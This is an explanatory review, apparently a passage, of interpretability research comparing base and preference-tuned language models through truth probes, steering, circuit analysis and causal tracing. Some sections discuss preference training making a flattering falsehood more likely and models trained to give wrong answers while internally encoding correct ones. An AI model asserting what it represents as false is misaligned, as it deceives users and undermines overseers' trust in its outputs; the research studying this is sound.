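# Comparing base and preference-tuned language models on the same internal representations

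## Base models, tuned models and how their internals are compared

A large language model starts as a base model, a network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers then train the base model further to make a chat system, a step called post-training. The tuned model has essentially the same architecture as its base model but different weights. Researchers can therefore give both networks the same sentence and compare the numbers each computes on the way to its output. This comparison can help show whether post-training changes the information a model carries about the world or how the model uses that information to produce an answer.

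### From base model to chat model

The classic recipe comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, who turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into the instruction-following InstructGPT. They began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote model answers, and training on a set of about 13,000 prompts raised the probability of those answers token by token. SFT thus keeps the objective of pretraining and changes the text. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a single score r. Its loss treats the chance that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 as σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the SFT model so that its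 answers earned high scores. Ranking, reward model and reinforcement learning together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for the SFT model, x for a prompt and y for an answer. RLHF then maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the answer probabilities of π have drifted from those of π₀, and β sets the price of that drift.

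Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, trains directly on pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, with the loss

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the SFT model, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. The derivation starts from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

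In that solution, preference training reweights the answers that the SFT model could already give. Suppose the SFT model gives a flattering falsehood odds of 1 to 4 against a correction, and the reward model scores the flattery one point higher. With β at 0.5, the odds grow by a factor of e², about 7.4, and the falsehood becomes the more likely answer at roughly 1.8 to 1. A network could reach the new odds through a small change near its output or through a different encoding of the facts, and the objective does not distinguish between the two because it does not involve activations. Rafailov and colleagues describe the aim as selection, where a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold without asserting it in half of its answers. Finding out whether training achieves the aim in that way requires examining the network's internals.

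### What a released "Instruct" model has been through

Current pipelines are longer. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document one from end to end, with every checkpoint public. The base model is pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, trained on 100 billion more in a "midtraining" phase, and then extended to long documents. Next come SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and reasoning traces, so even the "base" checkpoint has been trained on assistant-style text. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that SFT for the Instruct model starts from the SFT checkpoint of Olmo's reasoning variant, Think, rather than from the base model, so Instruct inherits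 the effects of that earlier training.

A difference between a base model and its Instruct version may come from any of several training stages, so the comparison alone cannot show that preference training caused it. Finding no difference doesn't rule out an effect of preference training either, since one stage may undo what another did. A model family with a public checkpoint after each stage helps separate these effects. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses three such families for this reason (Tülu 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 at 13 billion). It leaves closed models out of its primary tests because they offer no base model for comparison.

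An SFT checkpoint from a different developer only partly helps to separate the effects of SFT from those of preference tuning. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compare Llama-3.1-8B with Meta's own Instruct version and with an SFT model trained on the separate Tülu data. Both tuned models start from the same base, but neither was built from the other, so they differ in training data as well as training stages. Separating the stages matters because SFT, which uses no preference judgements, can itself change a model's answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested whether models could tell AI-written from human-written German texts, and traced the change in answers to SFT in the two models that had checkpoints for each stage.

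### Activations, probes and directions

A language model computes a vector, called an activation, at each layer and token position. This vector usually holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most of the experiments use activations from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Attention lets the activation at one position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the activation at the full stop of a sentence can carry information about the whole sentence.

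A linear probe reads a property off an activation by a weighted sum. To build one for truth, researchers run a model on statements whose truth they know and collect the activations. The simplest choice of weights is the difference of means,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation over true statements and μ⁻ the average over false ones. The vector θ is a direction: moving along it leads from the typical false statement to the typical true one. The probe scores a new activation x by the product θ · x, and σ(θ · x) turns the score into a probability.

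Cosine similarity compares a direction from one model with a direction from another. For vectors a and b it equals a · b divided by the product of their lengths, which gives 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, so even a cosine of 0.5 is far higher than chance would produce. Many studies measure the quality of a probe by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the researcher's cut-off between "true" and "false".

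### A worked example

In a toy example, a model's activations hold only two numbers, and the data are two true and two false statements. In the base model, the true statements average (2, 1) and the false ones average (−2, −1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (4, 2), so a statement's score is four times its first number plus twice its second. Scores above zero count as true. The table shows the results of applying this probe to the base model and to two imaginary tuned versions of it.

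| Statement | Base activation | Score | Tuned: shifted | Score | Tuned: rotated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True A | (3, 1) | 14 | (3, 5) | 22 | (−1, 3) | 2 |
| True B | (1, 1) | 6 | (1, 5) | 14 | (−1, 1) | −2 |
| False A | (−3, −1) | −14 | (−3, 3) | −6 | (1, −3) | −2 |
| False B | (−1, −1) | −6 | (−1, 3) | 2 | (1, −1) | 2 |

In the shifted version, tuning has added 4 to the second number of every activation. The probe now classifies False B as true, so its accuracy drops from 100% to 75%. Both true statements still score higher than both false ones, so the AUC remains 1. Refitting the direction on the shifted model gives (4, 2) again, with a cosine of 1 to the old one. Subtracting the tuned model's own average activation, (0, 4), restores the accuracy to 100%. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have mistaken this offset for damage.

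The rotated version turns every activation by ninety degrees, which lowers the base probe's AUC to 0.5. A new probe with direction (−2, 4) still separates the statements perfectly, and its cosine with the old direction is 0, so the information is still present but encoded along a different direction. A transfer experiment therefore needs two scores on the tuned model, one from the base model's probe and one from a probe fitted on the tuned model itself. The gap between them measures how far the encoding has moved.

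### Shared coordinates and fixed prompts

Two networks that start from different random weights need not represent truth, or anything else, along the same axis, so comparing their directions would first require a learned translation from one space to the other. But SFT starts from the base model's weights, and RLHF or DPO usually starts from the weights SFT produced. Before the first update, the tuned model's directions are therefore identical to the base model's, and any later misalignment comes from tuning. The output of one checkpoint's lower layers can even be fed into the upper layers of another, which Laubrock and others call model stitching. This would make little sense if the two checkpoints did not share most of their coordinates.

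A tuned model starts from the base model's weights, but its internal representations may end up different. The KL penalty constrains only output probabilities, and some pipelines omit it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 does not use one.

An activation depends on every token before it as well as on the weights, so a comparison between models also has to control the prompt. Chat models normally receive text inside a template, with special tokens that mark the start and end of each user and assistant turn. If the tuned model gets the template and the base model gets bare text, a difference in activations may come from the tokens rather than the training. Du and colleagues avoid this by giving base, SFT and Instruct models the same prompt. It shows two true and two false statements with their labels, then the statement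 to judge. The labelled examples also let a base model pick up the task without training in following instructions.

Testing both models only in plain text, however, would miss what chat tuning adds at the template tokens, and Laubrock points to earlier comparisons in which much of what it adds appears there. Running both models in both formats would separate the effect of the tokens from the effect of the weights, but the base model would then be given tokens that may not have been in its training data.

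### Truth directions and causal tests

Comparisons of truth directions build on *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Several groups had already trained truth probes, but Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that some of them failed on statements with the word "not", which suggested that the probes tracked something correlated with truth rather than truth itself. Marks and Tegmark therefore wrote sets of simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, together with negations or opposites, and ran them through models of the LLaMA-2 family. The negated statements helped separate truth from plausible wording. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability the 70-billion-parameter model gave its text was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. Probes trained only to tell likely from unlikely text scored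 below chance on some of the sets where probability was a poor guide to truth, so the truth probes were detecting more than plausibility.

Marks and Tegmark used activation patching to find where the models held this information. They ran the model on a prompt that ended "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:" and on the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. They then repeated the Chicago run for each layer and position, replacing the single activation there with its counterpart from the Toronto run, and recorded how much the log probability of "TRUE" rose relative to that of "FALSE". The replacement mattered at the city name, at the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the last position, where the answer forms. The activations at the end of the statement appeared to store the model's assessment of whether the whole statement was true.

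A probe may classify well by using information that the model never uses. Steering can test whether the model uses the probe's direction. Marks and Tegmark added the truth direction θ to the activations h of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones. On their scale, 0 means no effect on the answer, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones, or the reverse. They took directions from statements about cities and their negations and tested them on Spanish–English translations in the 13-billion-parameter model. The difference of means scored 0.85 from false to true and 0.97 from true to false. Directions from logistic regression, the more usual way to fit a probe, scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although the two kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well. Marks and Tegmark explain that logistic regression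 adjusts its weights to avoid interference from other features, which can help the probe classify examples but move its direction away from the one the model uses.

Marks and Tegmark compared model sizes but did not compare training stages. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, while in the 70-billion-parameter model they separated along the same direction. Marks and Tegmark also concede that uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", a limit that applies to every later result that uses their data. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason to expect a truth direction before any tuning. It describes a one-layer toy model trained on text in which true statements tend to appear beside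 true ones and false beside false. The model first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false linearly, which improved its predictions of the text that followed.

### The wrapper and reshaping hypotheses

If pretraining already supplies a truth direction, post-training might not change it. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave an early statement of this idea in *LIMA*. Under their superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 selected prompts and answers, without preference training. On 300 test prompts, human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

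The result shows that a small amount of data can draw out a lot of behaviour, and that a model may not need preference training to give decent answers. But it concerns outputs, so preference training could still change a model's knowledge when developers do use it.

Two papers present evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) found that performance in mathematics, coding and multi-step questions kept improving as a power law with more fine-tuning examples, and concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that superficial changes are enough for safety and detoxification but leave a persistent gap on grade-school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

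Part of the dispute is about words such as "knowledge". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) uses a measurement instead, the size of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough to adapt models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to strong performance on some tasks. For the models followed through training, however, getting the best results from a pretrained checkpoint took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training cut that size by orders of magnitude, making existing abilities far easier to reach. But program size does not show what happened to the representation, because a short program can also flip the sign of one important direction.

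Two hypotheses about how tuning changes a model's internals lead to different expectations for the comparison. The wrapper hypothesis, whose name comes from experiments with small models, is that tuning adds a small transformation and leaves the underlying capabilities and knowledge unchanged. The reshaping hypothesis is that tuning changes the underlying representations themselves.

| Measurement | Wrapper hypothesis | Reshaping hypothesis |
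|---|---|---|
| Probe transfer | The base model's probe does about as well on the tuned model as a probe fitted there, and the reverse | The transferred probe falls well short of the fitted one |
| Similarity | Matching directions have a cosine near 1, and the overall geometry, as scored by CKA (centred kernel alignment), barely changes | Directions turn and the geometry changes, also in the layers that encode content |
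| Factual recall | Patching finds facts in the same places, and activations from one model work in the other | The places move, or the activations no longer work across models |
| New features | Learned dictionaries of features find few new ones, mostly for format, style and refusal | Many new features appear, including some for factual content |

In real models, tuning can preserve the representation of truth while rebuilding that of some other property. High overall similarity doesn't show that every property was preserved, because one direction among thousands can change with little effect on the total. A wrapper in this sense also need not be in the last layers. In Laubrock's authorship task, tuning mainly changed how the model used information in the text to answer, but the weights responsible for the change in answers were in the early layers.

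### Separating belief from assertion

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) noted that measuring a model's honesty would require comparing its output with its "belief". Because they could not look inside the model, they measured whether its outputs were true instead. A probe offers a candidate measure of belief, which here is shorthand for a truth value that the activations encode and that steering shows the model uses.

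Suppose a base model labels a false statement "FALSE" and its tuned version labels it "TRUE". If the base model's probe, applied to the tuned model, still scores the statement as false, and steering along the same direction still changes the answer, then tuning has changed the model's assertion but not its belief. If the probe now scores the statement as true, and a new probe fitted on the tuned model does too, then the representation itself has changed. If the old probe fails but a new one still scores the statement as false, then tuning has changed the encoding but not the verdict, as with the rotation in the worked example.

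Laubrock's measurements show that a model's internal representations can distinguish two classes even when its answers do not, and that tuning can make the answers better or worse. On authorship, linear probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not. Post-training made those answers worse, lowering their sensitivity by an average of 0.34 in d′, a signal detection measure of how well the two classes are told apart, regardless of bias towards one reply. On the truth of negated statements, probes were at or near ceiling in every model, including the base models. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected their answers.

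## Small-model experiments that suggested a thin wrapper

The experiments behind the wrapper hypothesis used networks small enough for researchers to control what the networks learned. Nobody has a full list of what a large base model can do before tuning, so it is hard to check whether tuning preserved or deleted a capability. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by building the capability themselves and then fine-tuning against it. Over the next few months, three other groups published related findings on models of natural language. Of the four studies, only the one on toxicity used preference training.

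### Training a letter counter to count something else

Jain and colleagues first used Tracr, a library that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models. They compiled a program that counted the a's in a string, then fine-tuned the network to count b's instead. Some versions of the tuning data contained a spurious cue, in that the number of b's always exceeded the number of a's by a fixed amount q. A network could then answer correctly by counting a's as before and adding q, but it would fail on strings without that relation.

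In a second setup, the network learned its capability from data. Jain and colleagues trained a transformer of about 3 million parameters on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that generates sequences through random choices. Tokens at the start of each string named the task, such as counting a. The letter to count was b in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples, depending on the version. They then fine-tuned the model to count only b. The cue, one more b than a, appeared in anywhere from none to all of the fine-tuning strings.

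They define a capability by splitting an input into a part that names the task and a part x that holds the data. A model has the capability f if a linear readout at some layer gives f(x) for every input that names the task. The final output need not be correct, so a model can keep a capability it no longer uses. After tuning, the model may compute g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper. In the letter task, f counts the a's and g adds q.

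### Pruning, probing and reverse fine-tuning

When pretraining had included very few requests to count b, the tuned model counted b well only on strings with the cue. Jain and colleagues looked for a wrapper in these models by pruning (setting to zero) the neurons whose removal should most reduce the error on the old task. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate (the size of each weight update), removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a, and accuracy on the new task fell. The pruned network could still produce the old count through its original output layer, which would be unlikely if tuning had rebuilt the count in a different form.

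Linear probes could also still read the number of a's from the tuned models. The probes' accuracy varied across layers much as it did in the pretrained model, except when the learning rate was higher and the model had little earlier training on b. But Jain and colleagues fitted these probes on the tuned models, so the probes would also work if tuning had rotated the encoding, as in the earlier worked example. The pruning result is therefore stronger evidence for a wrapper.

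A third test, reverse fine-tuning, retrained the tuned model on its old task, counting a, and measured how fast the ability returned. After 10,000 steps of tuning, models that already had some ability to count b from plenty of earlier practice relearned to count a in 100 to 1,000 steps. Those with little practice needed about 3,000. A comparison model, which had learned to count b and then had to learn a, took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate. The models where pruning had exposed a wrapper needed only about a third fewer steps than the comparison model.

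Jain and colleagues also trained models to give a wrong answer whenever the input asked for the old count. Probes still found the count, and reverse fine-tuning restored it about as quickly. In another variant, several tokens had named the same task during pretraining, and fine-tuning used only one of them. If the model had practised enough on b before fine-tuning, it still counted a perfectly when the input used one of the other tokens, so fine-tuning had changed which inputs triggered the old count without removing it.

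Fast revival suggests that something useful survived, but it does not prove that training restored the original mechanism. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models whose behaviour researchers had changed by editing the weights directly. Later fine-tuning brought back much of the original behaviour in some cases, but no run reversed more than 2% of the edit, so the models had reached similar behaviour in a different way.

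### The TinyStories check

To test the idea on ordinary language, Jain and colleagues trained models of 91 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories with instructions such as "include a twist". They then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, using three datasets. All three left out stories with twists. The second also attached the twist instruction to stories without twists in general, and the third used it to replace the foreshadowing label on such stories. Afterwards, they trained each model on twist stories again. Their control was a model that had seen no twist stories in pretraining. The table gives the share of generated stories with a twist, as judged by a separate classifier, for models fine-tuned at a medium learning rate.

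| Model before retraining on twists | 0 steps | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned without twist stories | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Tuned with the twist instruction on twist-free stories | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Tuned with the twist instruction replacing foreshadowing | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Control, no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Only the model in the second row started at the same level as the control, so it is the fairest comparison. It relearned twists faster, but the control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Nearly every percentage is a multiple of 1/16, rounded, which suggests samples of about 16 stories, too few for a difference of a few stories to mean much. The loss on twist stories is better evidence. Within 30 to 300 steps, the tuned models' loss fell to a level that the control never reached. Probing also showed that tuning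 had removed only a little of the information about twists.

### When a wrapper forms and when the capability changes

The compiled letter counter shows most clearly how the outcome depends on the learning rate and the data. The table gives its accuracy at counting b after fine-tuning and what Jain and colleagues saw in its attention patterns.

| Learning rate | Cue in tuning data | Accuracy on strings with the cue | Accuracy on strings without it | Attention after tuning |
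|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never | 100% | 100% | Original pattern distorted |
| 0.1 | Always | 100% | 0.7% | Still on a |
| 0.01 | Never | 96.3% | 98.8% | On b, and still on a |
| 0.01 | Always | 98.3% | 0.2% | Still on a |
| 0.001 | Never | 1.2% | 27.2% | Still on a |
| 0.001 | Always | 94.3% | 2.2% | Still on a |

When the cue was always present, the network kept its old computation and adjusted the result, even at the highest learning rate. Without the cue, it had to learn to count b. It mostly failed at the lowest rate in the table, and at the middle rate it added the new skill alongside the old one. At the highest rate it learned the task perfectly but distorted the original mechanism, and Jain and colleagues could not revive the old capability in a model tuned at that rate.

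A wrapper formed when the model had a capability that nearly solved the new task, a cue supplied what that capability lacked, and updates were small. Jain and colleagues call such a capability "weakly relevant" because it fits the tuning data but fails more generally. If pretraining had already taught the model to count b, tuning mostly amplified that ability, and the model ignored the cue unless it was perfectly reliable.

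Even in these toy experiments, learning rates do not carry over from one network to another, because what counts as small depends on the computation that tuning might disturb. A second compiled network found the fifth-largest letter in a string by sorting the letters and then reading one position. Fine-tuning at 0.001, a rate too low to teach the first network to count b, could destroy the second network's sorting step. Only a rate of 0.0001 left the sorting intact and changed the reading step.

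### What preference training changed in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, isolated the effect of preference training by applying DPO directly to GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer base model, with no SFT stage. They trained on 24,576 artificial preference pairs rather than human judgements. Each pair contrasted GPT-2's ordinary continuation of a Wikipedia sentence with one that a classifier had steered towards toxic language. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, with only a small loss in general language quality.

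Lee and colleagues traced this drop to the MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which alternate with attention in each layer. An MLP block adds the following sum to the residual stream x:

Σ φ(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Each neuron i has a key vector kᵢ, which determines how strongly the neuron responds to x, and a value vector vᵢ, which it writes into the stream. The function φ lets large positive values through and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. Lee and colleagues compared the value vectors with the direction of a toxicity probe and found some that made insults and obscenities more likely.

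DPO barely changed the toxic value vectors. Like every set of weights in the tuned model, they had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their counterparts in GPT-2. But their neurons activated less, because the residual stream that reached them had shifted by a consistent offset, away from the region that activates them.

The offset came from tiny changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the offset, which makes sense because most neurons are inactive at any moment and have slightly negative activations. If an inactive neuron has an activation of −0.05 and tuning changes its value vector by −u, its contribution to the stream changes by +0.05u. One such change is negligible, but thousands of them can shift the stream enough to avoid activating the toxic neurons. Lee and colleagues also showed that the change could be reversed,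 which returned toxicity to about its original level.

The result resembles a wrapper in that the old capability remained and the model bypassed it. But the change was spread out, whereas in the toy models it was a localised addition near the output. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the KL penalty in preference training spreads the change out, while ordinary fine-tuning, without this penalty, can make large local changes. But the penalty applies to outputs, so it does not directly require small changes to the weights. Training also converged after only about 6,000 pairs, which may be another reason the weights stayed close to their starting values.

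Later work confirmed that the weights barely move but revised the explanation for the drop in toxicity. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2024) studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models of up to 8 billion parameters. Setting the toxic neurons in each original model to their average post-DPO activations reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, with slightly more than half pushing away from toxicity and the others towards it. Copying the post-DPO activations of the four groups of neurons that pushed away from toxicity reproduced 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction, depending on the model.

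Both studies suggest that preference training can change behaviour substantially while leaving nearly all the weights in place. But neither study measured truth, and a model can avoid toxic wording without changing any fact it represents, so the finding may not extend to training that rewards a false claim.

### A shared mechanism for tracking objects

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how tuning improves a skill. In their task, a model reads where seven objects are ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and then completes "Box F contains the". Their base model was Llama-7B. One tuned version, Vicuna, was tuned on user conversations with chatbots, and two others, Goat and FLoat, on arithmetic. Goat used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small added matrices and freezes the original weights, while FLoat used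 full fine-tuning.

Prakash and colleagues found that a circuit of 72 attention heads in the base model matched the whole model's accuracy on the task. An attention head is a unit that moves information between token positions. Some heads detected the position of the right object in the text, others passed that position on, and a last group used it to fetch the object's name. They then tested the same 72 heads in the tuned models, replacing the output of all other heads with averages.

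| Model | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, base model's circuit alone | Share of accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B (base) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 100% |
| Vicuna (conversations) | 0.67 | 0.65 | 97% |
| Goat (arithmetic, LoRA) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 89% |
| FLoat (arithmetic, full tuning) | 0.82 | 0.72 | 88% |

Random circuits of the same size scored close to zero. The heads also kept their roles after tuning. To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran the base model and an arithmetic-tuned model on the same input and copied head outputs from the tuned model into the base model. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object's name raised the base model's accuracy to that of the tuned model. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped. The base model could use these activations without translation, so the two models must have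 kept compatible coordinates at those points.

When Prakash and colleagues searched for the arithmetic models' circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the originals. Tuning therefore did more than add a thin wrapper, but it enlarged and sharpened an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one.

Vicuna, the only chat model in the comparison, barely improved at the task, so the evidence for strengthening comes entirely from models trained on arithmetic. The study has no preference-trained model, and Prakash and colleagues caution that it covers a single task. Tracking boxes also tests how a model uses information in its prompt, not its stored knowledge of the world.

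### Correct answers inside models trained to err

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) come closest to separating belief from assertion in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, the model learned to accept a sum for Bob if its first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned eight base models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, which produced 96 "quirky" models.

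Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct answers in Alice's prompts, then applied them to Bob's. They expressed the result as the share of a performance gap that the probe recovered:

(AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling came from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, and the floor from one trained on the wrong answers in Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. A probe trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones recovered 75%, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The activations therefore encoded the correct answer even where the model had learned to give a different one.

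This worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes followed the model's false output, as one would expect if a late step converted the right answer into the trained error. Most of the models were tuned with LoRA, which limits how much tuning can change. In a comparison that left out the largest model, using full fine-tuning instead of LoRA lowered the best method's recovery on hard questions from 76% to 69%.

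The design also favours preserving the right answer, because each model still had to answer correctly for Alice and training penalised it for failing to. Preference training has no such penalty if human raters reward the same misconception in every context. Several datasets also asked "Does Bob think that…?", and an answer that is wrong about the world can correctly describe what Bob believes. The models may therefore have learned to describe a mistaken person rather than to assert a falsehood.

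A similar limit applies to later work on hidden knowledge. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. They recovered the word from both the model's behaviour and its internals, but the model needed some representation of the word to produce useful hints.

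### From toy tasks to large chat models

Research from 2026 often supports the idea that tuning reuses existing mechanisms. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a study by Gupta and Gupta in which SFT and DPO made models better at using the context they were given, largely through mechanisms the starting model already had. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) summarises several studies in which fine-tuning mainly changed which inputs activate an ability, and losses on other tasks came from conflicts between these triggers rather than from overwriting. This matches the toy models that still counted a's when a different token named the task.

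How far this holds seems to depend on the type of training. *Many Biases, One Circuit* also cites Zhang and colleagues, who found stronger and more widespread activity inside models after online reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own fresh answers, but weaker or inconsistent changes after DPO. A result from DPO alone may therefore underestimate what a full post-training pipeline does. New factual content may be another exception. According to the research reviewed in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT leaves the places where facts are stored unchanged, but forcing new knowledge into a model during SFT disrupts its internal consistency and makes it hallucinate more. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) still treats whether training surfaces old capabilities or teaches new ones as an empirical question, and offers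 a formal framework for measuring it.

The toy experiments establish that a model can stop showing a capability without losing it, so behaviour alone cannot prove deletion in a model of any size. The experiments cannot show how often wrappers form in large chat models, because Jain and colleagues chose the tasks, cues and learning rates that produced the wrappers. Their networks also learned exact procedures such as counting, whereas a chat model's representation of truth has to cover a vast number of unrelated statements, and tuning could alter it for some topics but not others.

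The conditions under which a wrapper forms are more informative than the fact that wrappers exist. Preference training that mainly changes tone or willingness to answer resembles the toy cases, because the base model already has the relevant abilities and small updates can redirect them. Long reinforcement learning, or training that repeatedly rewards the same false claim, is much less like the toy cases. For these kinds of training, the small-model experiments provide methods for testing a large model but little basis for predicting the outcome.

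## Where facts are stored before and after tuning

The small-model experiments did not show whether the tuning used for real chat models moves or rewrites facts. Du and colleagues tested this in the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They measured where in the network a fact affects the answer, then moved activations from one model to another to see whether they still worked. These tests only require the model to judge a finished statement. Producing a fact from memory is harder, and some tuned models do much worse at it than their base models.

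### Causal tracing step by step

Du and colleagues used causal tracing, a variant of the activation patching that Marks and Tegmark had applied to the Chicago and Toronto prompts. For example, the false statement "The city of Seattle is in France" and the true statement "The city of Paris is in France" differ only in their subject. Each statement goes into the prompt described earlier, which contains labelled examples, and the same model makes three forward passes, or runs from input to output.

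1. The model processes the Paris statement, and the researchers record its activation at every layer and token.
2. The model processes the Seattle statement, and they record the activations again.
3. The model processes the Seattle statement once more, but they replace one activation with its counterpart from the Paris run.

They repeat the third pass for every combination of layer and token, and each time they calculate

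M = log [ P("TRUE") / P("FALSE") ]

Suppose the model normally gives the Seattle statement a probability of 0.05 for "TRUE" and 0.95 for "FALSE", so that M is about −2.9. If one replacement changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, M rises to about 1.4, so the activation from the Paris run must have carried information that distinguishes Paris from Seattle. If M stays near −2.9, the later layers made little use of whatever that activation held.

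Strictly speaking, the facts are stored in the weights. The method finds the influential activations that hold the facts after the model has retrieved them, though Du and colleagues call these "knowledge-storage locations." Two of the seven datasets are about which of two numbers is larger, so they test comparison more than memory.

### How closely the maps agree

Du and colleagues averaged M over many pairs to get one map per model. They kept only statements with the same arrangement of tokens, such as a three-token city and a one-token country, so that the positions lined up. In both families, replacements mattered at the subject, the object (the country) and the last token of the prompt.

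They then correlated the base model's map with each tuned model's map across all layers and positions. The table gives the Llama results, including the largest difference at any single location, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Pairs | Base and Instruct: correlation | Largest difference | Base and SFT: correlation | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 238 | 0.9923 | 0.4 | 0.9962 | 0.2 |
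| Negated cities | 215 | 0.9853 | 0.4 | 0.9947 | 0.2 |
| Larger than | 406 | 0.9969 | 0.3 | 0.9978 | 0.1 |
| Smaller than | 487 | 0.9805 | 0.5 | 0.9855 | 0.5 |
| Spanish–English translations | 25 | 0.9945 | 0.3 | 0.9975 | 0.2 |
| Negated translations | 33 | 0.9822 | 0.5 | 0.9792 | 0.5 |
| Facts from the tuning data | 55 | 0.9978 | 0.2 | 0.9969 | 0.2 |

The Mistral results look similar, with correlations between 0.97 and 0.999 except for the SFT model on negated translations, where the correlation was −0.08. That model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% on false statements, so almost any replacement seemed to produce the right answer, which made the map largely uninformative.

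The last row of the table covers facts that appear in the tuning data. Tuning might leave facts about cities alone because its training data rarely mention them, so Du and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 100 facts from the Tülu data behind the SFT models and write a false version of each. The maps still agreed, but the paper's examples, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris, are facts that any base model of this size should already know. The dataset therefore tests whether tuning moves familiar facts when the tuning data repeat them, and provides little evidence about how tuning stores new ones.

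### What averaging and rescaling remove

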